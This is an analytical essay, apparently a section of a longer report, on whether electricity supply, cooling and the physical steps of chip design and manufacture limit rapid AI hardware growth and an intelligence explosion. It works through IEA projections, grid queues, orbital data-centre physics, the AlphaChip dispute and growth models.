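
Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, up 17% from 415 TWh in 2024. It projects 950 TWh in 2030. World consumption was 28,200 TWh in 2025 and should reach 33,600 TWh by 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres' share would therefore rise from 1.7% to 2.8%.

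AI accounts for much of the increase. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. That is growth of about 25% a year, far below the 80% a year that chip sales imply. The illustrative table below starts from 30 GW at the end of 2025. It assumes that sites run at full power, chips keep getting 40% more efficient each year and world electricity use grows 3.6% a year.

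| Growth in AI power per year | Where the rate comes from | Growth in compute per year | AI power, end of 2030 | AI reaches 10% of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | IEA projection to 2030 | 1.75× | 90 GW | About 2038 |
| 1.5× | AI-focused sites in 2025 | 2.1× | 230 GW | About 2032 |
| 1.8× | Chip sales and efficiency | 2.5× | 570 GW | About 2030 |

In the bottom row, AI sites would have to add about 140 GW during 2029. The IEA expects the world's electricity use to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year, equivalent to 126 GW running all the time. AI would need more than all of that growth, leaving nothing for electric cars, factories or air conditioning. The recent pace can't last to 2030 unless people build power plants much faster than the IEA expects.

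Even optimistic forecasts for AI imply that growth will slow somewhat. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that American AI data centres could reach 100 GW by 2030. If only a third of the world's 30 GW was in the United States at the end of 2025, growth of 1.8-fold a year would take the American total to about 190 GW by the end of 2030.

### Whether efficiency lowers total use

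Better chips and software may worsen the power problem that people often hope they will solve, because making something cheaper to use encourages people to use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Total energy is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task, so if efficiency halves the energy per task and people then run three times as many tasks, consumption rises by half.

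The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Google cut the energy needed for a typical request to its Gemini model 33-fold in one year, according to S&P Global. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity. If every task had needed only a tenth as much energy as before, the amount of work would have had to grow 15-fold.

Active users only tripled, so most of the extra work must have come from each person asking for more. Generating video, reasoning at length and running agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Better efficiency helped make these uses affordable.

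In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an efficient model. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania argued that DeepSeek had demolished the case for urgently building many more gas-fired plants. It accepted that cheaper AI would probably increase demand in the long run, and demand rose within the year.

Total use has risen despite gains in efficiency, but that doesn't prove efficiency caused the rise. Demand can surge for other reasons, as the 2023 boom in chip spending showed. The rebound is also not guaranteed. Lovins (2025), a long-standing advocate of energy efficiency, recalls that the American coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Actual demand was far lower, and Lovins warns that utilities and investors could now overbuild by more than $100 billion.

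Where power is already scarce, operators will usually use more efficient chips to run more compute rather than to save electricity. For example, an operator with a 100-megawatt connection who installs chips that are twice as efficient can run twice as much compute and still draw 100 megawatts.

### From the chip to the outside air

A chip does no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. In an ordinary data centre, fans blow air over metal fins attached to the chips, and the warm air leaves the room. The heat that a fluid can remove is

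heat removed per second = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

A cubic metre of water absorbs about 4,200 kilojoules for each degree it warms, 3,500 times as much as a cubic metre of air, which absorbs about 1.2.

Air cooling worked well when a rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a large refrigerator, drew 10 or 20 kilowatts. The densest racks of Nvidia's Blackwell generation draw up to about 150 kilowatts, newer designs are moving towards 300, and manufacturers are preparing for racks that draw a megawatt. The IEA finds that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and expects another fourfold rise by 2027, when one rack could draw the same amount of power as 65 households.

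The table below shows why air cooling fails at these densities. Its figures are illustrative calculations for a rack with a front opening of 1.2 square metres and a coolant that warms by 15 °C.

| Rack power | Air needed per second | Wind speed through the rack | Water needed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kW | 8 m³ | 7 m/s | 2.4 litres |
| 300 kW | 17 m³ | 14 m/s | 4.8 litres |
| 1 MW | 56 m³ | 46 m/s | 16 litres |

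To cool a one-megawatt rack, air would have to blow through it faster than the winds of many hurricanes. The fans would also use far too much electricity, because the power they need rises with roughly the cube of the airflow.

Liquid cooling avoids this. As Ostrovsky describes it, a coolant flows through metal plates, where it picks up heat from the servers, then passes that heat to a separate stream of water that carries it outdoors. The operator can cool the water by blowing air over a radiator, as in a car, or by letting some of it evaporate. On hot days a site may also need chillers, which work like refrigerators.

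Choosing between radiators and evaporation means trading electricity against water. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a 100-megawatt site that got rid of all its heat this way would lose about 3,600 cubic metres a day, or one and a half Olympic swimming pools. Radiators need almost no water, but their fans and any chillers use more electricity, especially on hot afternoons when the grid is already under strain. Liquid cooling reduces this trade-off because the coolant can run hot. If it leaves the rack at 50 °C, even air at 35 °C can cool it without a chiller.

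Texas may have to choose between saving water and saving electricity. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres' water use in September and may seek a law requiring water-efficient cooling. Such a law could raise demand for electricity on a grid already struggling to connect new sites.

### How much better cooling could save

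Engineers measure the overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total power drawn by the site ÷ power drawn by its computing equipment

For example, a site with a 100-megawatt connection and a PUE of 1.25 has 80 megawatts for its computers. Cooling, power conversion and lighting use the other 20. If all this overhead disappeared, the PUE would be 1 and the site could run 25% more compute. At recent rates, chips gain that much efficiency in about eight months. Eliminating the overhead would allow 50% more compute at an inefficient site with a PUE of 1.5, equal to a little over a year of chip progress, but only 10% more at a very good site with a PUE of 1.1.

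Better cooling is therefore useful, but it is another one-time gain. PUE also counts fans inside the servers as computing equipment, so it can miss some of the savings from replacing them with liquid cooling. If AI chips use 40% of the site's power, they get only half of the 80 megawatts that reach the computers in this example. The other half goes to other processors, memory, networking and losses inside the servers, where there may be more room for savings than in the cooling system.

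Cooling makes a site more expensive and harder to design, but the physics of liquid cooling does not prevent much larger growth. Electricity supply is the more serious limit.

### The queue for power

A limit is binding if relaxing it would raise output and relaxing the others would not. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, calls electricity the most acutely binding limit on American computing capacity. In January 2026 Elon Musk predicted that companies would soon, possibly within the year, make more AI chips than they could switch on.

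America has enough electricity to run its data centres but has trouble getting it to them, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). A new power plant now waits a median of 55 months for a grid connection, up from less than 20 in 2005. S&P Global reports queues of six years or more in important markets. Grid companies also need transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. These now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026).

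Gas turbines are scarce too. The American manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). In late October the company expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026). It has since forecast 150 GW by the end of 2027, which would effectively sell out its factories through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). GE Vernova plans to make 30 GW a year by 2030, a large increase for one company. But if the 1.8-fold trend continued, AI sites alone would need several times 30 GW of new power in 2030, and GE Vernova also has other customers.

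In Texas, government action as well as equipment shortages is delaying data centres. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* describes two pauses. On August 3, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped its first group study of large users and stopped approving the switch-on of data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On September 21, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. Officials were issuing permits again by November 16, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's audit reports are due on December 10.

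The 474 GW in the Texas queue greatly overstates real demand, because a developer can ask for a connection without having customers, money or chips. The whole grid's record peak is only a little over 90 GW. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it placed 66 GW in its top category and another 128 GW in a second one, and excluded 302 GW from the first study. Even the top category would add load equal to nearly three-quarters of the record peak.

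### Why power may be easier to get than it looks

Researchers at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky gives the main economic reason, which is that electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can probably pay extra for power. Five years of electricity for an H100 cost about a tenth as much as the chip, so tripling the price of electricity would have raised the combined cost by 18%.

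AI companies have a strong incentive to build their own power plants. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. By its estimate, an AI company could earn this back in about 20 days by selling access to its models, because a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year. That revenue can't be typical, because if all 30 GW of AI capacity earned as much, the industry would take in $3 trillion a year, while the reported annualised revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $135 billion. Spread over 30 GW, that is $4.5 billion per gigawatt, so the plant would cost a little more than a year's revenue. Companies may still be willing to pay, since chips worth far more than the plant would otherwise sit idle.

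Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generators, including 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. As large turbines sold out, buyers turned to engines and fuel cells, and 22 manufacturers now have large orders, up from 12 a year earlier. But on-site power will run only about 3 GW of American computing equipment by the end of 2026, and the IEA expects just 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030. The IEA also calculates that a site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand, so 75 GW of generators could supply 44 to 58 GW. SemiAnalysis, which published the count, sells data on this market, but most of the gap between the two forecasts probably comes from how many orders each expects to become working plants.

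Evidence from individual projects supports both sides. xAI, Musk's AI company, brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by using gas turbines. The developer of Project Jupiter, a much larger Oracle site in New Mexico, has had to change its plans repeatedly. It applied to install turbines whose permitted pollution would fall just below a federal threshold, received more than 7,000 public comments, and withdrew the applications in April 2026. It switched to fuel cells, but the state's supreme court suspended the new permit process in August. The gas pipeline was due that month but did not yet have an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the site to have its full 2.45 gigawatts of power in mid-2028.

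Data centres could also connect to existing grids sooner if they agreed to use less power at the busiest times. Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could supply another 76 GW if data centres gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Mother Jones (2025) reports that the estimate comes from Duke University research, which also found that giving up 0.5% would free nearly 100 GW, with cuts lasting less than three hours on average. According to S&P Global, an Nvidia system has reduced a data centre's power use by 25% during grid stress without interrupting critical work.

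This is probably the cheapest large source of power available, but the estimate covers generation across whole regions, and a particular site may still lack the wires to receive it. Ostrovsky also points out that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

Epoch AI estimates that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about 2.1 years, measured from the start of construction until a site reaches 1 GW. The estimate draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. That is fast for such a large project, but the figure leaves out time spent waiting for permits and connections before construction, and it excludes projects that never start.

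There is little sign that Musk's prediction has come true. In November 2026 Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Some chips may be waiting for power in particular places, but companies would not be competing for more chips if they had a large surplus they couldn't switch on. Both power and chips seem to be limiting growth, and power could easily become the tighter limit as memory makers expand production.

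### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX and Google, among others, have proposed putting data centres in space, where some orbits have almost constant sunlight and nobody has to wait for a grid connection. People often object that chips would overheat there because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can still lose heat by radiating it:

power radiated = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here A is the area of the radiator, T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε is how well the surface radiates, up to a maximum of 1. A flat panel at 60 °C with an ε of 0.9 radiates about 1,250 watts per square metre from its two sides. Radiating 1 GW of heat would take about 0.8 square kilometres of panel, or somewhat more because the panel would also absorb heat from the sun and the Earth. The radiators would still be smaller than the solar panels, which would need about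 2.9 square kilometres to supply that gigawatt if they turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity.

Launch cost is a bigger obstacle. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt for panels, radiators and computers, which is probably optimistic, a one-gigawatt orbital data centre would weigh 10,000 tonnes. A gas power plant of that capacity on the ground costs about $5 billion, and five years of gas might cost another $1.5 billion. Even if the solar panels and radiators were free, launching the orbital version would cost less than this only at prices below $650 a kilogram. List prices are now roughly $1,500 to $4,000 a kilogram.

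A rocket carrying 100 tonnes would have to fly 100 times for each gigawatt. On the 1.8-fold trend, AI needed about 24 GW of new power in 2026. Putting that much in orbit would take 2,400 flights, several times the world's annual number of launches. Technicians also couldn't easily repair the computers or replace them every few years with better ones. Orbital data centres are physically possible and might become affordable if launch prices fell several-fold, but they can't relieve the shortages of the next few years.

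### A delay on the ground, with a distant ceiling

The IEA expects bottlenecks to make very rapid growth less likely in the next few years, but it sees a chance of higher demand after 2030 as manufacturers expand. This suggests that bottlenecks will delay growth rather than stop it. Better chips also make up for part of the delay. If power reaches a planned site two years late, the company can fill the site with chips that are about twice as efficient, so it opens with about twice the compute originally planned.

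If shortages slowed growth enough that AI took until 2035 to reach 10% of the world's electricity, or about 460 GW, it would then have 15 times the power it had at the end of 2025. If chips also became 40% more efficient each year, the world would have about 440 times as much AI compute as at the end of 2025. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, AI compute would reach that level in 2032, so the shortages would delay it by about three years.

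Growth would slow much more after that if AI could not take a larger share of the world's electricity. Compute could then increase only about 1.45-fold a year, as chips became more efficient and the electricity supply grew by a few per cent. Even that rate would end as chips approached the limits of present transistors. AI's share could exceed 10% if AI were valuable enough to outbid other users or pay for a much larger supply. But its share has less room to grow than Davidson and colleagues assumed. They estimated that it could rise a hundredfold, from between 0.1% and 0.3%. At full power, 30 GW is already about 0.9% of world electricity, so the share could rise only 11- to 32-fold before reaching the same final level. The solar power that they expected to supply most of the further growth also needs land, factories and grid connections.

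Limits on electricity and cooling matter most for an intelligence explosion that depends on making more and more chips, because each round of growth would need new power plants as well as new chip factories.

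## Whether AI can speed up the design and manufacture of chips

AI can drive hardware progress only by shortening the time it takes to turn an idea for a chip into working computers. Engineers have used software to help design chips for decades, and AI now does some of the design work itself. Manufacturing involves chemistry, heavy machinery and construction, where cleverer designers may make much less difference.

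### From an idea to a working chip

Engineers begin designing a chip by choosing its architecture, which means deciding how many arithmetic circuits and how much memory it should have, and how to connect them. They then describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, which resembles computer code, and test that description thoroughly, because correcting a mistake after manufacture means making the chip again. Software translates the description into logic gates. Engineers arrange the gates and wires on the silicon and check that signals will arrive on time and that the chip won't use too much power.

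The finished design goes to a factory, usually one of TSMC's. Machines there use ultraviolet light to print a pattern on a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Chemicals remove part of the surface to leave one layer of the circuit, and the factory repeats this for every layer. It then joins the processor to its memory, and the buyer installs the package in a data centre.

| Step | Kind of work | Typical time |
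|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Thought | 18–36 months for all the design steps together |
| Circuit code and verification | Thought | Included above |
| Layout and final checks | Thought | Included above |
| Fabrication and packaging | Physical | Many months to make a useful number of chips |
| Installation | Physical | About two years if a new gigawatt-scale site is needed |
| New chip factory, if needed | Physical | Years |

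The design times are for the most advanced chips and come from Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. Sequoia has invested in a company that wants to shorten them, so it has a reason to emphasise how slow design is. It also estimates that designing a chip for TSMC's 3 nm process costs $600–650 million, 50% to 70% of which is human labour. The total is a lot for a start-up, but only about 0.3% of what the world spent on AI chips in 2025. Cheaper design would therefore do little to lower the price of chips that sell in huge numbers. It would matter more for specialised chips that would sell too few units to cover today's design cost.

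### AlphaChip and its critics

The best-known attempt to automate chip design is a neural network that a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described in a 2021 paper in *Nature*. The team trained it to do one part of layout, the placement of large ready-made blocks called macros, many of which are memory. The position of the macros affects the length of the wires, and so the chip's speed and power use.

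The system, later named AlphaChip, places macros on a grid one at a time. A conventional program then positions the small gates in clusters, and a formula scores the layout on wire length and on how crowded the components and wires are. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system's neural network to favour placements that score well. Training the network on earlier blocks first can reduce the time it needs for a new one. In the peer-reviewed paper, the team reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers.

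Google went on to use AlphaChip to help design its own chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts 10 AlphaChip layouts in one version of Google's TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in Trillium, the version after that. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims that using AlphaChip improved the chips and shortened the design cycle. Its evidence is a graph of how much shorter the wires were than in layouts by Google's engineers. The graph does not show how much faster or cheaper the finished TPUs became.

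Critics objected that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, and others at Google argued in 2022 that a much older method, simulated annealing, did better when properly set up. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve its score, and sometimes keeps one that worsens it to avoid getting stuck. An academic group that tried to reproduce AlphaChip reached a similar conclusion.

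Goldie and colleagues replied that the academics had not trained the network on other chips first. They said the academics had also used half as many GPUs and a twentieth as many processes for gathering experience as the original study, stopped some runs too early, and tested the network on outdated chip technology. *Nature* investigated the original paper and published an addendum in 2024, which Goldie and colleagues describe as upholding their work. They also note that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and Mirhoseini now have a commercial interest too, since they run a company that grew out of AlphaChip.

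The academics answered most of these complaints with new tests. For *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, later revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues took the trained network that Google released in 2024, ran it for longer, used about ten times as many processes to gather experience, and added more modern test chips. The table shows their results for one processor, laid out in an older 45 nm technology. The timing shortfall is the total amount by which signals arrive late, so lower is better.

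| Method | Wire length, compared with AlphaChip | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, already trained by Google | 100% | 1,487 | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 87% | 3,013 | 11 hours |
| Commercial software from Cadence | 70% | 356 | 20 minutes |
| Human expert | 78% | 322 | Under 12 hours |

In this comparison, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as simulated annealing and about 8,000 times as much as the commercial software. In other tests, across nine combinations of chip and technology, AlphaChip had a smaller timing shortfall than annealing in six, but annealing produced shorter wires in seven. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six tests on larger designs.

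These tests are strong evidence against the claim that AlphaChip is generally better than older methods. They are weaker evidence about how well it works on Google's own chips, because outsiders can't train it on earlier TPUs and then test it on blocks from later ones. Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip beat two commercial programs in a blind test inside Google in 2020, by 13 blocks to 4 against one and 15 to 1 against the other, but licence terms prevent them from publishing the comparison. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that its layouts are good enough for very expensive chips, but not that it brought those chips out much sooner. If a human expert can place the macros in under 12 hours, automating that job can save months only when engineers have to repeat it many times.

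### Language models as circuit designers

More recent systems work on the circuit description itself. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. The change passed the usual checks, and Google included it in a forthcoming TPU. The announcement does not give the resulting gain in speed or power.

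AlphaEvolve also made a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a chip, 23% faster. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of that time. At the recent rate of improvement, the price-performance of chips rises by 1% in about nine days. The cut in training time came from software running on existing chips, so it belongs to the software loop. The larger effect may be on engineers' time, since Google says that AlphaEvolve reduced this kind of work from weeks to days.

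A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. The paper also reported that the system took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. These are company claims without published comparisons, but they describe actual use rather than plans.

Academic results are easier to check and more modest. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, had AI agents design circuits for 11 tasks. When the agents first described a circuit in a higher-level language and then refined the detailed code, the circuits ran 2.6 times as fast on average as when the agents wrote the detailed code directly. This compares two ways of using AI, so it doesn't show how either would do against experienced engineers. The researchers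 also ran the tests on FPGAs, chips that users can rewire after manufacture, and did not make any new chips.

Researchers are working on the other design steps too. *Beacon* (2026) uses agents to choose an architecture by searching combinations of hardware settings. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026), a review of the field, cites Cadence's February 2026 announcement of ChipStack, an agent for design and verification. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) offers 353 tasks for testing agents on layout, a use it describes as underexplored.

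AI has shortened design most for simple chips. *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026) describes a trial in which 18 school pupils with no experience worked in eight groups with an AI assistant. Every group produced a working design in 90 minutes, using 130 nm technology, which is about two decades old. SlashGear's *World's First AI-Designed CPU Paves Way For 'Self-Evolving Machines'* reported that in 2023 a Chinese team had an AI system design a processor in about five hours, compared with an estimated 5,000 hours for people. The processor was only about as fast as an Intel 486 from the early 1990s. Faster design does little for the hardware loop if the resulting chips are thirty years behind.

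### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025 with the stated aim of having AI design the chips that will run the next generation of AI. Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced in January that it had raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, with Nvidia's venture arm among the investors.

In October 2026 Goldie said that companies could afford custom chips for many more uses if designing one took a week, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). The founders plan to optimise a whole chip at once, whereas engineers usually divide it into dozens of blocks. Goldie also expects demand for compute to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, and says better chips will have to help meet it. Better chips could supply only a small part of that increase, because present transistor technology has room for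 about a 200-fold gain in efficiency, according to the central estimate in an earlier section.

Ricursive has not yet shown that it can design a competitive chip. Shortly after the January funding, CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* reported that the company had no commercial chip or public benchmarks. It compared Ricursive with two other new companies that had reached similar valuations before selling anything, Recursive and Unconventional AI. Ricursive has since released an open model, Ripple-65B, which is a general-purpose version of the model in its design platform. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* covers Ripple-65B, but the results it gives are for coding tests, on which the model beat some much larger ones.

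It is also unclear which design steps the week would cover. Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* reports that Ricursive is targeting the work that comes after engineers have settled the architecture and written and verified the circuit code. If those earlier steps still took a year, the full design cycle would take more than a year even with a one-week layout.

| Work | Better chip? | Faster design? | Evidence |
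|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Google says yes; outside tests are mostly unfavourable | Layouts in under six hours | Peer-reviewed but disputed |
| AlphaEvolve | A leaner circuit, gain not stated | Some tasks in days instead of weeks or months | Company claims |
| Ding and colleagues | 2.6 times as fast as a simpler AI method | Not the aim | Academic paper |
| Chinese processor, 2023 | No | Five hours instead of 5,000 | Academic paper |
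| Ricursive | Nothing published | One week is the goal | Company aim |

### Eighteen times the research for the same progress

Today's tools can't settle how much AI could speed up chip development, because future AI might do all the thinking in chip research. The best evidence on what that thinking would achieve comes from the history of Moore's Law. The peer-reviewed study *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

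"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research by adding up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing by the average wage of educated workers. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired each year. The paper measures output by the number of transistors on a chip, which grew at a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. With continuous compounding, the number doubles every two years.

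Over 43 years, the number of transistors doubled 21.5 times. An 18-fold rise in research is about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 18), so

r = 21.5 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 5.2

This is close to the figure of about 5 that Davidson and colleagues start from, and far above 1, the point beyond which feedback would make progress accelerate. Ideas became much harder to find, since each doubling took more research than the last, but the number of transistors rose about three million-fold while the research needed to keep up the pace rose only 18-fold. If better chips had increased the supply of researchers even roughly in proportion, the industry would have had far more research than steady progress required, and progress would have sped up. Better chips did not add human researchers, so companies had to hire more of them.

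Other ways of counting research give different values for r. The increases in research in the table below come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and the other columns are illustrative calculations. The last column assumes, as Davidson and colleagues do, that thinking accounts for 60% of the research input.

| Spending included | Rise in research | r for all inputs | r for thinking alone |
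|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest industry measure | 8-fold | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Main measure | 18-fold | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Broadest industry measure | 26-fold | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Every value is above 1, though the bottom row is probably the least informative, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and relied on research done elsewhere.

The last column is lower because the spending also paid for laboratories and equipment, which AI would not multiply. Even after multiplying by 60%, the figures may be too high, because this method assumes that more thought can keep making up for a lack of equipment. If the elasticity of substitution between thought and equipment were 0.5, unlimited thought with the same laboratories and equipment would make research at most 2.5 times as fast, and r would no longer matter much.

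There are other reasons to think that 5.2 is too high. The definition of r uses all the research ever done, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured research per year. Total and yearly research would have risen by the same factor only if research had grown at the same rate before 1971. The industry was young then, and if all its earlier research had amounted to six years' work at the 1971 rate, the total would have risen about 43-fold by 2014 and r would be about 4. The number of transistors is also an imperfect measure of value for money. Asterisk reported that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, even though the number on each chip kept rising. However, AI chips have kept getting cheaper per calculation.

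A sudden increase in research might also achieve less than a gradual one. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could duplicate one another's work if their number doubled within a year. To check their results, they assume that research output rises only as the number of researchers to the power 3/4. Even then, a thousand times as many AI researchers would speed up progress about 180-fold, before accounting for any shortage of equipment.

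### What instant design would leave unchanged

Research productivity is a poor guide to how long a new chip takes. If a chip takes 24 months, with 12 for design and 12 for making and installing it, AI that made design ten times as fast would cut the cycle to 13.2 months. Even with instant design, the cycle would take 12 months, so no AI could more than double the pace by speeding up design alone. Price-performance has recently grown 49% a year. If cycles came twice as often and each brought the same gain, it would grow about 122% a year, and a tenfold improvement would take a little under three years instead of nearly six.

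That is a considerable gain, but it happens only once, and it depends on new designs alone continuing to deliver the same improvement. The table applies the same arithmetic to other parts of the industry. All the times are illustrative assumptions.

| What AI improves | Thinking | Physical work | Speed-up with instant thinking | Speed-up if physical work also takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
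| Chip design for an existing factory | 12 months | 12 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| A better lithography machine | 24 months | 36 months | 1.7 times | 3.3 times |
| Another factory of a known type | 6 months | 36 months | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |

Lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, would be especially hard for AI to speed up. According to Epoch AI, only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. One of these machines weighs 165 tons, so even an excellent new design would take a long time to build and install. Building a factory involves less new thinking, so AI's designs would save even less time there.

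Better design can sometimes make chips much faster without new manufacturing technology. Asterisk notes that Google's third-generation TPU was two to four times as fast as Nvidia's V100, although Google made it with a less advanced process. This supports the view that AI could make early gains through chip design while slower improvements were still under way. But much of Google's advantage came from specialising the chip for AI, which provides a gain only once.

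Manufacturing research also depends on experiments. In 2023 Asterisk described a laboratory transistor with a gate 0.34 nanometres long, far smaller than anything in commercial chips. But mass production means making many billions of transistors on each chip with very few defects, and researchers have to make trial wafers to confirm that a new material will allow this. If each trial took three months and depended on the result of the last, 20 trials would take five years, however quickly AI analysed the results. More equipment would let researchers run separate trials at the same time, but it wouldn't shorten that sequence.

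### Robots and simulation

Davidson and colleagues reply that better AI would shorten the physical steps too. Accurate simulation could replace some trial wafers, and robots could build factories faster by working around the clock and in greater numbers. Nothing in physics requires a factory to take years to build. Davidson and colleagues also point out that robots could speed up the final assembly of a factory well before they could make all its machines and the equipment used to make those machines.

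Most of the evidence so far is about simulation. Google DeepMind says Substrate, a chip-manufacturing start-up, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software several times faster. Such software predicts how light will form a pattern on the wafer, so engineers can correct the pattern before they print it. Substrate can now run much larger simulations, which may reduce failed trials, but Google DeepMind doesn't claim Substrate has produced a working chip sooner. Researchers also have to check any simulation against real wafers, particularly for new materials, where they have the least data and would most like to avoid experiments.

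AI has produced useful improvements in chip design, but there seems to be no comparable public result for robots building or equipping a chip factory. Automated vehicles already carry wafers between machines in modern factories, so much of the remaining production time goes to processing and waiting for a free machine. More robots would not shorten either unless they also built more machines. Robots could plausibly speed up factory construction in the long run, but there is very little sign of this so far.

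## What growth models say when the parts are combined

AI might make chip design much faster while factories stay slow, and the combined effect is hard to predict by intuition. A growth model turns each assumption into an equation, so a reader can change one at a time and see which of them produces explosive growth, but the model can't show whether that assumption is true.

### Adding a minimum delay

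In the earlier example, AI does all chip research and r, the returns to research, is 2. Successive doublings of price-performance then take 24, 17, 12, 8.5, 6 months and so on, so price-performance would become infinite after about 82 months.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 12 months, because factories need that long to adopt a design and make enough chips. The first three doublings still take 24, 17 and 12 months, and every later one takes 12. This is fast exponential growth, but it never becomes a singularity in the strict sense.

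This minimum also limits each year's chips to a twofold improvement. A looser assumption is that new chips arrive once a year but can improve by any amount, and that AI researchers work all year on the chips installed at its start. The table compares these illustrative cases.

| Illustrative case | Time until chips are 1,000 times as good | Growth after that |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 20 years | One doubling every two years |
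| AI does it, no doubling in under 12 months | 11.4 years | One doubling a year |
| AI does it, new chips once a year, any gain allowed | 10 years | Faster than exponential, but finite on every date |
| AI does it, no delay | 6.6 years | Infinite after 6.8 years |

The third case soon becomes absurd. The chips delivered after 11 years would be more than 200 times as good as those delivered a year earlier, and that is about all the improvement still possible with present transistors. It is therefore realistic to limit the gain per generation, though the limit need not be exactly twofold.

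A delay rules out a strict singularity only if it can't keep shrinking. If each doubling also cut the 12-month minimum by 10%, the later doublings would take 12, 10.8, 9.7 months and so on, and growth would become infinite after about 13 years. Whether the delay prevents a singularity therefore depends largely on whether better AI would shorten the slow steps, as Davidson and colleagues reply. A fixed minimum of one day would also prevent a strict singularity, but the difference wouldn't matter in practice to people living through it.

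*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such a delay, between an improvement in AI and the resulting rise in research productivity. In its model, the delay, the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of research together determine whether progress runs away and how soon anyone would notice.

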